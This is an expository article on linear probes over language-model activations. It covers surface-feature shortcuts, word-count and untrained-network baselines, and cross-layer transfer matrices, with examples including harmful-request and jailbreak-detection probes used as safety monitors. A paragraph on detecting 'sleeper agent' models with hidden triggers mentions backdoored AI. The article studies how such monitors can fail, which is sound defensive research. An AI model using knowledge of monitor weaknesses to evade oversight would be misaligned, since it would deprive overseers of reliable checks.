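# Cross-layer probe transfer as a test for surface-feature shortcuts

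## What a probe measures and how a surface cue can mislead it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether they contain information about a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or whether a request is harmful. The network stays frozen while the probe trains. Probes began as research tools, but some now serve as monitors. Google DeepMind uses them in its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Because the model computes its activations anyway, a probe adds very little computation, whereas having a second language model read every message could double it.

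A probe can score well by relying on surface cues instead of the property it is meant to detect. If the harmful requests in its data happen to be long and full of words like "explosive", a probe that detects only length and those words will appear to detect harm. Cross-layer transfer is one of several tests for this problem. A researcher trains a probe on one layer of the network and then scores it, without retraining, on the activations of another. (The literature also uses "transfer" for moving a probe to a new dataset or model. Below, it means transfer between layers of one model unless stated otherwise.) How much this test can prove depends on what information a layer makes available to a probe and how the probe's training uses it.

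### From tokens to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This vector, called the token's embedding, is the same wherever the token occurs. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (Llama 3.1 8B has 32). Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. An attention module brings in information from other tokens (only from earlier ones in models that generate text), and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token's vector separately. A token's activation at a given layer is its vector after that layer.

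A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it, and the running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the sum out, leaving aside some rescaling steps, as

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (attention output of layer k + MLP output of layer k), for k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the embedding. That first term matters a good deal for probing. It is still in the sum at the last layer, so a trace of which word stood at this position can survive all the way up unless some layer writes a vector that cancels it. Anything layer 2 has added about length can survive in the same way.

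### Training a linear probe and reading its score

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for harmful requests. She collects 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, labels them y = 1 and y = 0, runs each through the model and stores the activations at one layer, often near the middle. A request has many tokens but the probe returns one score, so she must also choose how to combine the tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists options including using only the last token, averaging over all tokens and taking the highest-scoring token.

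A linear probe computes a score s = w·h + b from the activation h, where w is a vector with one weight for each number in h and b is an offset. The logistic function turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and training adjusts w and b to minimize the average logistic loss, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. This loss is close to zero for a confident right answer and grows without limit as a wrong answer becomes more confident. Each example changes w by an amount proportional to (y − p)h. This moves w towards the activations of harmful requests that scored too low and away from those of harmless requests that scored too high. As a result, w points along whatever separates the two groups of vectors, whether or not that difference has anything to do with harm.

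The researcher then tests the probe on requests held out of training. Accuracy is the share of requests that the probe classifies correctly at a chosen threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and a value near 0 means that the probe separates the classes but ranks them backwards.

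Accuracy and AUROC can differ widely. Suppose a probe gives two harmful requests scores of 2.0 and 0.5 and two harmless ones scores of 1.0 and −1.0, and classifies any request scoring above 0 as harmful. It classifies three of the four correctly, so its accuracy is 75 percent. Its AUROC is also 0.75, because the harmful request has the higher score in three of the four possible pairings of a harmful with a harmless request. Adding 3 to every score preserves the order, so AUROC stays the same, but all four requests then lie above the threshold and accuracy drops to 50 percent. Such a shift is quite likely when a probe is applied to activations from a layer it was not trained on.

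Good ranking does not guarantee a usable threshold either. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) examines pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic. A harmful request can score higher than its harmless partner but lower than harmless requests in other pairs. When scores overlap in this way, lowering the threshold to catch more harmful requests also blocks more harmless ones.

### Surface features, shortcuts and semantic encoding

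The harmful requests among the 2,000 might average forty words and often contain "explosive", "bypass" or "untraceable", while the harmless ones average twelve words and ask about recipes and capital cities. Length and vocabulary are surface features, which can be identified without understanding the text. Punctuation, format and an example's source dataset are also surface features. A surface feature becomes a shortcut when it correlates with the label in the probe's data and the probe uses it in place of the intended property. A semantic encoding is a representation that still follows the intended property when wording and format change. It would put a short, polite request for a former partner's new address, from someone who wants to frighten her, on the harmful side, and a long question about how museums display old explosives on the harmless side.

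Surface cues and meaning are harder to separate than the definitions suggest, because words are evidence about meaning. A request for a bomb recipe, for example, will usually mention a bomb. A probe can give some weight to such words and still work, but it is a faulty detector of harm if it relies on them alone.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains why the usual held-out test misses this. It sorts decision rules by how far they generalize. Some rules work only on the training examples, and a held-out set exposes them. Others, called shortcuts, work on any data drawn from the same source but fail elsewhere. For example, one classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and used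 that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. A random split of the original scans could not have revealed this, because the tokens appeared in both the training and test sets.

Algebra shows the same thing for a linear probe. Suppose the activation is h = m·u + c·v plus other material, where direction u tracks harm, the perpendicular direction v tracks length, and m and c are each +1 or −1. If every harmful request is long and every harmless one short, then m = c throughout, and the two directions affect the score only through the sum w·u + w·v, where w is the probe's weight vector. A probe with all its weight on u and a probe with the same weight on v therefore agree on every training item and every held-out item. With the penalty on large weights that most researchers add, the probe relies more on whichever feature moves the activation further. If length moves it three times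 as far as harm does, about nine tenths of the score will come from length. In real data the correlation is weaker than this, and probes will mix the two directions.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in seven models and found accuracy above 98 percent on held-out data from the same datasets. Probes trained with one common dataset caught only 12 to 43 percent of the requests in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests they had not seen in training. The 98 percent accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of performance on AdvBench. This drop alone does not show that the probes used shortcuts, because AdvBench may contain other kinds of harm, and accuracy on a set of purely harmful requests would also collapse if all the scores had simply shifted below the threshold. Not every probe fails this way. In *Structured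 but Silent* (2026), probes for the capabilities that a query demands beat a word-count classifier by 12 to 23 percentage points on queries with deliberately misleading wording.

### What a high score leaves open

The most pressing doubt about the harmful-request probe is whether a classifier could have got the label from the surface of the input alone. Most of the available tests address this doubt. A researcher can train a classifier on surface features only and compare it with the probe, apply a probe trained on one layer to another, build test sets in which the cue and the meaning disagree, measure what a layer adds beyond the words, or remove the cue. There are several tests because each can fail in its own way.

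A probe can also memorize its training labels. An activation in a large model has thousands of numbers, and a linear probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Testing on held-out items guards against this when the items are new, but it works less well when the same words appear in both the training and test sets, because the probe can then store a label for each word. Control tasks measure how much a probe can achieve this way by attaching random labels to the same inputs.

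Finally, the model may not use what the probe finds. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses, which is what one would expect of a running sum. Only interventions, in which a researcher changes the activation and observes the output, can test whether the model uses the information.

Whether the model relies on the direction a probe finds matters more for some claims than for others. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. It reached an AUROC above 99 percent, although the prompts used to fit it contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. Someone who wants an alarm can accept that result without knowing whether the model relies on the direction, but claiming that the model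 "knows" it is about to defect requires much more evidence. Either way, a probe that relies on a shortcut makes a bad alarm, because the shortcut will fail when the data change.

### Layer-by-layer probing and the suspicion of early layers

The practice of fitting a separate linear probe at every layer goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Alain and Bengio trained each probe to predict an image's class from one layer of an image classifier. Training a linear probe is a convex problem, meaning that any local minimum is also a global one, so differences in error between layers reflect the layers rather than chance in the fitting. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error fell at almost every step, from 0.99 at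 the raw image to 0.31 at the last block.

No layer can contain more information about the image than the image itself, but Alain and Bengio argue that depth changes the form of that information. The network rearranges it until a linear classifier can use it, so a linear probe measures how accessible a property is to such a classifier. A probe can also do well on a layer that has learned nothing. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the random layers of an untrained network cut the probe's error from 8 percent to 2 percent.

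Probe accuracy for a photograph's class rises with depth because the network takes many layers to work out the class. A property carried by the words themselves can be decoded from the first layers, where activations are still close to the embeddings and each token's embedding is the same in every context. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models for the identity of the word at each position. In English, linear probes recovered it with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers, and accuracy fell with depth. If a probe for a supposedly abstract property scores near its best at layer 1, the simplest explanation is that it is detecting particular words.

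Wang and colleagues' harmful-request probes worked almost as well at the first layer as at the last. In three models, first-layer probes reached 94 to 98 percent on held-out data, against more than 99 percent at the last layer. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives a more direct view by tracing a toxic-language probe's score back through the network. It found that two features in the first layer carried most of the signal.

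A probe on a late layer can also rely on a surface cue, because the residual stream can carry early content upwards and some surface properties hardly fade. Li and Subramani found that a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, stayed readable at 0.9 to 1.0 through all layers in English. A high score at an early layer shows that the label was available after little computation. Testing transfer between layers is meant to determine whether the probe at layer 20 uses the same signal, which the early score alone can't show.

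### How length gets into an activation

Vocabulary reaches the activations through the embeddings. Length has no token of its own and arrives by other routes.

One such cue is position. The last token of a forty-word request sits further along than the last token of a twelve-word request, so anything that marks its position also marks the request's length. Even models with no explicit position signal learn absolute position within the first few layers, probably by counting the preceding tokens, according to *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022). *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that a single layer can be enough. If the token at position n spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it, the special token that opens the text receives a weight of 1/n, which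 reveals the position.

Many current models use rotary encoding, which is designed to mark only the distance between two tokens. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) found that absolute position still affects attention in three such models, partly because each token's attention weights are normalized over more terms the later the token appears. The effect was strongest over the first five tokens and small after about 25, as expected of a quantity like 1/n, so it should distinguish short texts from each other better than long ones. However, length can somehow be read well beyond that range. A regression in *LARFT* (2026), a study of how models follow length instructions, recovered the length of a finished response from its last token as early as layer 2 of Qwen2.5-7B, and the signal persisted through the network.

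The other route is averaging over tokens, which encodes length even though it might seem to remove it. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, averaged plain word vectors and used a classifier to sort each sentence into one of eight length bands. It was right 45 to 65 percent of the time, against 20 percent for always guessing the most common band, and replacing every word with a random one hardly reduced its accuracy. This happens because vectors that point in varied directions partly cancel, so the average of n of them shrinks roughly as 1/√n. A text four times as long therefore has an average vector about half the size.

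A linear probe cannot compute the size of a vector, but size still affects its scores. Shrinking h shrinks w·h, which pulls the scores of long texts towards the offset b. In models that open every text with the same special token, a probe can also read length linearly. Ruscio and colleagues show that this token's activation is constant across inputs, since it can attend only to itself. An average that includes it therefore contains a fixed vector divided by the number of tokens, n, so the average's component in that direction varies with length.

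In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used truth probes whose input depended on prompt length. They presented each claim twice, followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", and gave the probes the difference between the two versions' activations, at first averaged over the prompt. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the two versions have identical activations until the final token, and averaging divides the final token's difference by the prompt's length. The median prompt had fewer than 20 tokens in one dataset and about 195 in another, which made the same feature about ten times weaker in the second. When they switched from averages to the final token, the share of claims that one type of probe classified as true in the short-prompt dataset fell from 66 to 55 percent.

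## Checking how well surface features predict the label on their own

Since length and vocabulary can both reach an activation, the researcher with the harmful-request probe needs to know how well they would predict her labels without the model's help. Finding out is cheap and takes no new data. She keeps the probe's own division into training and test requests, trains some simpler classifiers on it and compares their scores with the probe's. Five baselines are worth running, roughly in order of effort:

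1. A length-only classifier receives the number of tokens or characters and nothing else. Whatever it scores comes from length or from something that varies with length.
2. A word-count classifier, or bag-of-words, receives how often each word occurs and ignores the order. Most researchers weight the counts by TF-IDF, which plays down words that occur in most texts. An n-gram version also counts short runs of words or characters. The score shows how far vocabulary and stock phrases give the label away.
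3. A probe on a different model uses activations from a text encoder (a network that turns a whole text into one vector) or from a small language model unrelated to the one under study. It shows how much another model can extract from the same text.
4. A probe on layer 0 uses the model's own word embeddings, before attention or an MLP has acted on them. It shows what the words carry one at a time, including which words resemble each other.
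5. A probe on an untrained network uses the same architecture with random weights. It shows how much a probe gains merely because the text has passed through a large nonlinear function.

The comparison is fair only if the baselines get as much tuning as the probe. A researcher who picks the best of 32 layers for her probe should also try several word-count classifiers and keep the best one. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* tried combinations of plain counts or TF-IDF with two kinds of classifier. The best combination still did clearly worse than the paper's probe on the evaluation datasets.

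Most of these baselines are old. *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) compared sentence vectors with sentence length, word counts, averaged word vectors and encoders with random weights. One task was to tell whether a sentence's main verb is in the past or present tense. Although no main verb form appeared in both the training and test sets, word counts predicted the tense with 77.7 percent accuracy, against 50 percent for guessing, because the other verbs in a sentence tend to share the main verb's tense. In 95 percent of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was the most common one in the sentence.

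### Length and word counts

A probe's score is hard to interpret without a word-count baseline to compare it with. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a language model would solve a problem, using activations from before it began to answer. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on programming problems and 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, answering once, on mathematics problems. TF-IDF, which uses only weighted word counts, scored 0.86 on the programming problems and 0.64 on the mathematics problems. The mathematics probe therefore beat its baseline by 0.20, while the programming probe beat its baseline by only 0.05 despite its higher score.

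In two of the comparisons, a surface-feature baseline beat the linear probe. For a DeepSeek model on programming, TF-IDF scored 0.83 and the probe scored 0.81. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics, question length alone scored 0.73 and the probe scored 0.68. Gaps this small may be noise, but these two probe scores still give no reason to think that the activations held information about success beyond the question's surface features.

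Length and vocabulary need separate baselines, because one can predict the label well when the other doesn't. The same researchers also predicted how hard human students had found a set of competition problems, and scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order is perfect and 0 when it is unrelated. Length scored 0.15, TF-IDF 0.72 to 0.74, and the probes 0.83 to 0.87. Someone who had run only the length baseline would have wrongly concluded that surface features barely predicted difficulty.

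Comparing a probe only with chance can greatly overstate how much it detects beyond surface features. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.2-3B to sort descriptions of situations into ten emotions. Its accuracy was 63.6 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. A TF-IDF baseline, which uses weighted word counts, reached 54.6 percent, so word counts could account for about 45 of the probe's 54 points above chance.

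For harmful requests, the result depends heavily on the test set. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words: one asks how to kill a Python process (a running program), another how to kill a person. Tsatsos always tested on types of prompt missing from the training data. Probes on four base models scored 0.88 to 0.93, word counts 0.68 and short character sequences 0.73. The margin is large, as one would hope on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On a second benchmark, OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts also sound harmful but come from other authors, the same probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the character classifier 0.64. For one of the four models the lead was only 0.03. (Wang and colleagues found no lead at all for their harmful-request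 probes over n-gram classifiers.)

Tsatsos's length baseline had a mean AUROC of 0.51 on XSTest, which is close to chance, but the values for the eight test groups ranged from 0.21, a mostly reversed ranking, to 0.83. Unsafe requests were mostly longer than safe ones in some groups and mostly shorter in others, so the two effects cancelled out in the mean. A researcher should therefore check the length baseline in each group before dismissing length.

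A test set can also include queries whose wording suggests the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* trained probes for three yes-or-no properties of a query: whether answering it requires outside information, whether it requires some processing, and whether it changes anything in the world. A prediction counted as correct only if all three labels were right, so random guessing would succeed one time in eight. On the ordinary test set, the probes on four models reached 93 to 95 percent and three text-only baselines reached 83 to 86 percent. The paper then tested them on 220 queries with misleading wording. For example, one query asks how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists, which sounds like a request to look up live inventory, but the number is already in the query. On these queries, the probes reached 58 to 62 percent and the baselines 36 to 39 percent.

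The probes' lead over the best baseline grew from 7–9 points to 20–24, which is good evidence that they used information the baselines lacked. But the probes also lost about a third of their accuracy. They may have relied partly on wording too, or the misleading queries may have been harder in some other way. We can't tell which from the scores.

One of the three labels in that study is whether a query changes anything in the world. The paper defines this by the query's literal verbs, so "find a hotel" counts as no change even if the user means to book one. When a label is defined by wording, a high word-count score is not evidence of a shortcut.

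### A probe on a different model

Text encoders and small language models represent meaning as well as words, so a probe on one of them can match the probe on the model under study without either probe using a shortcut. Such a match still undermines claims that the activation reveals something particular to the model under study, such as what it is about to do or what it prefers.

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used this control on Llama-3.3-70B. Given 100 mildly objectionable requests, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise, the model responded to 42 with a clarifying question instead of an answer. A probe on the last token before the response predicted which requests would get a clarifying question, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.87 at its best layer. Jalal-Kamali then trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B,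 a small model that had not produced these responses, and this second probe reached 0.72. It could not have been detecting a decision by the 70B model, so the 0.87 alone does not show that the first probe detected one. The likely explanation is that vague requests invite clarifying questions, and the small model also represents vagueness.

Chance is 0.50, so the small model accounts for more than half of the apparent success. Jalal-Kamali notes that part of the remaining 14 or 15 points may exist because the larger model represents the same prompt in more detail. With 100 items, a score of 0.72 also has a standard error of four or five points. A stricter control would be a model about the size of the larger one that responds differently to these requests, since it would represent the prompts about as well without sharing the behaviour.

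How much this matters depends on what the probe is for. The harmful-request probe is meant to detect a property of the text, so if a small encoder detects it equally well, the researcher could build her alarm from either one. *Structured but Silent* included a sentence encoder, E5, among its three text-only baselines. E5 did no better than word counts on the misleading queries, so the probes' lead on those queries didn't come simply from comparing a neural network with word counts.

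### Layer 0 and the exclusive-or

A probe on the averaged word embeddings is a word-count classifier in another form. If a request has tokens t₁ to tₙ with embeddings e(t₁) to e(tₙ), the probe's score is

w·h + b = (1/n) Σ w·e(tᵢ) + b.

Each token adds a fixed amount, w·e(t), to a layer-0 probe's score, regardless of the tokens around it. A word-count classifier also gives each word a fixed weight, but it learns each weight separately and has none for words missing from its training data. A layer-0 probe gives similar weights to words with similar embeddings, so what it learns from "wonderful" carries over to "glorious".

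In a small experiment on Gemma 3 1B, described in the personal blog post *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) trained probes to separate positive from negative adjectives in fixed sentence templates. The 144 training prompts and 48 test prompts shared no adjectives. Test accuracy was 100 percent at layer 0 and stayed at or near 100 percent through all 26 layers. A word-count classifier would have done little better than chance, because it would have had no weight for any of the test adjectives. The layer-0 probe could still classify them because they were close to training adjectives in embedding space.

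Leung then changed the label so that no single word could predict it. Half the prompts now contained a negation, and the label was the sentiment of the whole phrase, so "wonderful" and "not terrible" were positive, while "terrible" and "not wonderful" were negative. Negation flips the label, which makes it an exclusive-or of the adjective's sentiment and the presence of a negation.

No linear word-count classifier can solve this. The proof starts with a classifier that gives "wonderful" the weight p, "terrible" the weight q and "not" the weight r, with an offset b.

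| Phrase | Correct label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | positive | b + p |
| terrible | negative | b + q |
| not wonderful | negative | b + r + p |
| not terrible | positive | b + r + q |

The classifier needs p > q to rank "wonderful" above "terrible", but it needs q > p to rank "not terrible" above "not wonderful", because r adds the same amount to both. No choice of weights can therefore rank both pairs correctly. The two positive scores also have the same sum as the two negative ones, 2b + p + q + r, so one pair must lie inside the other on the number line or coincide with it. The AUROC is exactly 0.5 in either case. Dividing each score by the number of tokens, as averaging does, doesn't remove the conflict between p > q and q > p, so a layer-0 probe can't solve the task either. A classifier that also counts pairs of words could learn that "not wonderful" is negative, but only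 for adjectives in its training data.

At layer 0, Leung's probe scored 0.50, as expected. Its accuracy over the next three layers was 0.59, 0.64 and 0.56, which is hard to tell from chance with 64 test prompts. It then rose to 0.73, 0.88, 0.97 and 0.98 before reaching 1.00 at layer 8. Somewhere in those layers, the network had combined the adjective with the negation and represented the result in a form that a linear probe could use. Leung notes that this shows where the sentiment becomes readable, but not which parts of the network compute it.

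In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) placed two artificial features, each +1 or −1, in a 64-dimensional space and tested how well probes could predict whether the two were equal. A linear probe scored 0.501, while a quadratic probe, which can multiply the features together, scored 1.000. A linear probe can succeed on such a task only if the network has already computed the product.

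Two details can spoil a layer-0 baseline. Chat models usually end every prompt with the same marker tokens, whose embeddings are identical for every request. A layer-0 probe on the last token will then score at chance, however revealing the request's words are. Averaging over the request's tokens avoids this. Papers also number layers differently. Leung's layer 0 is the embedding, but Tsatsos's is the activation after the first transformer layer, where attention has already mixed information between tokens.

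### Why an untrained network can score well

The rise from 0.50 to 1.00 shows that Gemma's layers combined the words. It does not show that they had to learn how. Let a be +1 for a positive adjective and −1 for a negative one, and let m be +1 without a negation and −1 with one. The phrase is positive when a and m are equal. Two units of the kind found in many MLPs, which output their input if it is above zero and otherwise output zero, are enough to detect this:

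max(0, a + m) + max(0, −a − m) = 2 if a = m, and 0 otherwise.

Random weights would almost never produce exactly these two units. But a layer with hundreds of random units computes hundreds of different nonlinear combinations of a and m, and some weighted sum of them will give the probe the same result.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, state the general result, which follows from older work on random features. Let f(x) be a list of d random nonlinear features of an input x, and let z(x) be the property a researcher wants to decode. Suppose that z varies smoothly enough with the input. (The exact condition is that it lies in the space of functions belonging to the kernel, or measure of similarity between inputs, that the features approximate.) Then for any error ε above zero, once d is large enough, there will almost certainly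 be a matrix of weights W for which

E‖W f(x) − z(x)‖² ≤ ε,

where E is the average over inputs. In other words, with enough random features a linear probe can decode almost any smooth property, although nothing has learned it.

A simulation tested how wide an untrained network must be for a linear probe to recover two hidden coordinates from it. The coordinates passed through 256 random cosine functions and then through a small network with random weights. The probe's R², the share of the coordinates' variance it explains, approached 1 once the network was about 100 units wide. Beyond that width, a trained network had no advantage on this measure.

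The theorem doesn't specify how large d must be for a given property and a real network, so a researcher has to run the baseline. Kutluozen and colleagues did so for DINOv3, a vision model, using drawn scenes in which they knew the position of every person and animal. Probes explained 88 percent of the variance in position on the pretrained model and 33 percent on a copy with random weights, so training helped. But these probes all used the same fixed penalty on large weights, which affects an untrained network more because its features vary less and need larger weights to have the same effect. Tuning the penalty by cross-validation raised the random copy to 66 percent and reduced the pretrained model's advantage from a factor of 2.7 to about 1.4. An untuned baseline would therefore have greatly overstated the importance of training. The random copy did much worse on the animals, which were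 small, than on the people, and tuning did not remove this gap.

These results come from images. With language, the researcher must also decide whether to randomize the embeddings. If she randomizes everything, the untrained copy no longer places "glorious" near "wonderful", and that alone will make it fail on new adjectives. If she keeps the trained embeddings and randomizes only the layers above them, as Conneau and colleagues did with their random encoders, the baseline tests whether the layers had to learn anything. That version would be the informative one for the negation task. Leung's controls included shuffled labels and a bag-of-tokens classifier but no untrained copy, so we don't know how much of the rise over eight layers depended on training.

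### What strong and weak baselines leave open

A strong word-count baseline is a reason to suspect that a probe relies on surface features, but the probe may have reached the same score in another way. Lee and Kondor compared probes with TF-IDF classifiers trained on the labelled texts. They trained the probes on Qwen2.5-7B and transferred them to other models with a linear map fitted on unlabelled texts. They used three versions of each test set, including one without any text that contained any of the 50 words that best predicted the label for TF-IDF, and one with balanced classes and matched vocabularies. The table gives AUROC, with the probes transferred to Qwen2.5-3B.

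| Property | Classifier | Standard test | Keywords deleted | Vocabulary matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | TF-IDF | 0.904 | 0.751 | 0.706 |
| | Probe | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.852 |
| Sentiment | TF-IDF | 0.845 | 0.702 | 0.831 |
| | Probe | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.969 |
| Moderation | TF-IDF | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.725 |
| | Probe | 0.836 | 0.907 | 0.767 |
| Jailbreaking | TF-IDF | 0.982 | undefined | 0.828 |
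| | Probe | 0.934 | undefined | 0.778 |

On the standard toxicity test, word counts scored within five points of the probe, which left open whether the probe was matching keywords. Deleting the keywords lowered TF-IDF's score by 15 points and left the probe's unchanged, so the probe did not need those words. The deletion is somewhat unfair to TF-IDF, since Lee and Kondor chose the words by TF-IDF's own weights. A probe that relied on different words would also have kept its score. The toxicity probe did lose 10 points when Lee and Kondor matched the vocabularies, which suggests that it relied partly on words.

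In the jailbreaking test set, every attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules contained at least one of the 50 keywords, so removing examples with those keywords left no positive examples. A probe's score on the standard version of such a test therefore can't show whether the probe detects jailbreaks or just those words. Even with matched vocabularies, word counts still predicted the label better than the probe did.

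If a baseline predicts the label poorly, that rules out only the cues it was given, in the form it was given them. A word-count classifier would have failed on Leung's plain-sentiment task even though the embeddings revealed the label. By default, scikit-learn's TF-IDF tool converts text to lower case and discards punctuation, so a baseline that uses it can't detect that every harmful request in a dataset ends without a question mark. Linear baselines also miss cues that predict the label only in combination, as with exclusive-or.

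Too little training data can also weaken a baseline. Lee and Kondor's TF-IDF classifier for toxicity scored 0.668 when trained on 25 labels, 0.836 on 500 and 0.904 on all roughly 5,000 available. A word-count classifier must learn each word's weight from scratch, while a probe starts from activations in which related words are already close together. So with a few hundred examples, a probe can beat word counts by a wide margin even if it responds only to vocabulary. In that case the layer-0 probe is the better comparison, because it starts with the same advantage.

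The gap between the two scores is also a poor measure of how much the activation adds. A probe and a word-count classifier that both reach 80 percent may classify different requests correctly, so each may have information the other lacks. Conditional probing gives the probe both the surface features and the activation, then measures how much the activation improves prediction over the surface features alone.

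## Training a probe at one layer and testing it at the others

A transfer test can provide evidence on whether the harmful-request probes at layers 2 and 20 use the same signal, which surface baselines can't show. The test needs no new data, and it takes very little compute if the researcher has stored every layer's activations.

### Filling in the transfer matrix

For a model with 32 layers, the procedure has five steps:

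1. She divides the requests into a training set and a test set once, and keeps the same division for every layer.
2. She runs each request through the model and stores the activation after every layer, always at the same token position.
3. She trains one probe per layer on the training requests.
4. She freezes each probe and scores the test requests with it at all 32 layers.
5. She enters the results in a table with a row for each training layer and a column for each test layer.

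This table, the transfer matrix, holds 32 × 32 = 1,024 scores. The 32 on the diagonal are native scores, from probes tested at the layer where they were trained, and the other 992 are transferred scores. All layers share one split of requests into training and test sets because a request's activations at neighbouring layers are often very similar. If a request were used for training at layer 5 and for testing at layer 6, memorizing it would raise the layer-5 probe's transferred score.

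A transferred score is hard to interpret without the test layer's native score, which is the score of a probe trained and tested at that layer. For example, a layer-5 probe might score an AUROC of 0.70 at layer 25. If the native score at layer 25 is 0.72, the layer-5 probe captures almost all the signal a linear probe can find there. If the native score is 0.95, it misses most of that signal. The probe's score at layer 5 also matters, because a probe that scored only 0.71 there lost almost nothing when tested at layer 25.

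Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, computed such a matrix for a small eight-layer transformer trained to solve Sudoku. They used 243 yes-or-no probes, each for whether a certain digit already appears in a certain row, column or box. Probes trained on layers 1 to 3 failed at every later layer, while probes trained on any of layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly on the others in that range. Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the model first represents the state of the board at layer 4. If so, the early probes failed to transfer because the layers they were trained on contained little information about the board state for them to learn.

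### Why an unchanged probe can work at another layer

The residual stream is a running sum, so if u_k is what layer k adds for a given token, the activation at a later layer m is the activation at layer ℓ plus all the updates in between:

h_m = h_ℓ + u_(ℓ+1) + … + u_m.

A probe from layer ℓ with weights w and offset b therefore gives the score

w·h_m + b = (w·h_ℓ + b) + w·(u_(ℓ+1) + … + u_m).

When a probe with weight vector w is moved to a later layer, its score is the original score plus the dot product of w with the updates that the intervening layers add to the residual stream. Updates orthogonal to w don't change the score, however large they are. Moving a probe from a late layer to an early one subtracts the same updates. If a layer-20 probe relies on something that the network computes at layer 12, that signal is missing at layer 5, so the matrix of results by training and test layer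 need not be symmetric.

The argument depends on the layers sharing one set of coordinates, and two separate models don't share one. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved probes without changing them between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which both have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. On trivia tasks, these probes averaged an AUROC of 0.48, compared with 0.97 for probes trained and tested on the same model.

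Tsatsos notes that in the HuggingFace library, the vector returned for the last layer of a Llama or Qwen2 model has already passed through a final normalization step. The vectors for the other layers have not, so the sum may not hold for the last layer. This difference alone may explain a drop in the last row and column of the matrix.

How much the updates damage the ranking depends on their size relative to the gap between the classes. Suppose the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves (Gaussian distributions) with the same standard deviation σ and with means d′σ apart. The number d′, pronounced "d-prime", is the class separation along w in standard deviations. The score of a random harmful request minus that of a random harmless one is then also Gaussian. Its mean is d′σ, and its standard deviation is √2·σ because the two variances add. AUROC is the probability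 that this difference is above zero, so

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. A separation of 2 gives an AUROC of 0.92, a separation of 1 gives 0.76, and a separation of 0.5 gives 0.64.

The table below shows how different updates would affect a probe with a separation of 2 at its own layer. Amounts are in units of the original standard deviation.

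| What the later layers write along w | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or the same amount for every request | 2 | 0.92 |
| Unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 1.73 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 3.87 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 3 units less for harmful requests than for harmless ones | −1 | 0.24 |

When later layers add unrelated variation along the probe's direction, the transferred probe's AUROC falls even though the original signal is still in the residual stream. A new probe trained at the later layer can often use a direction with less of this variation, so its AUROC may stay high while the transferred probe's drops sharply.

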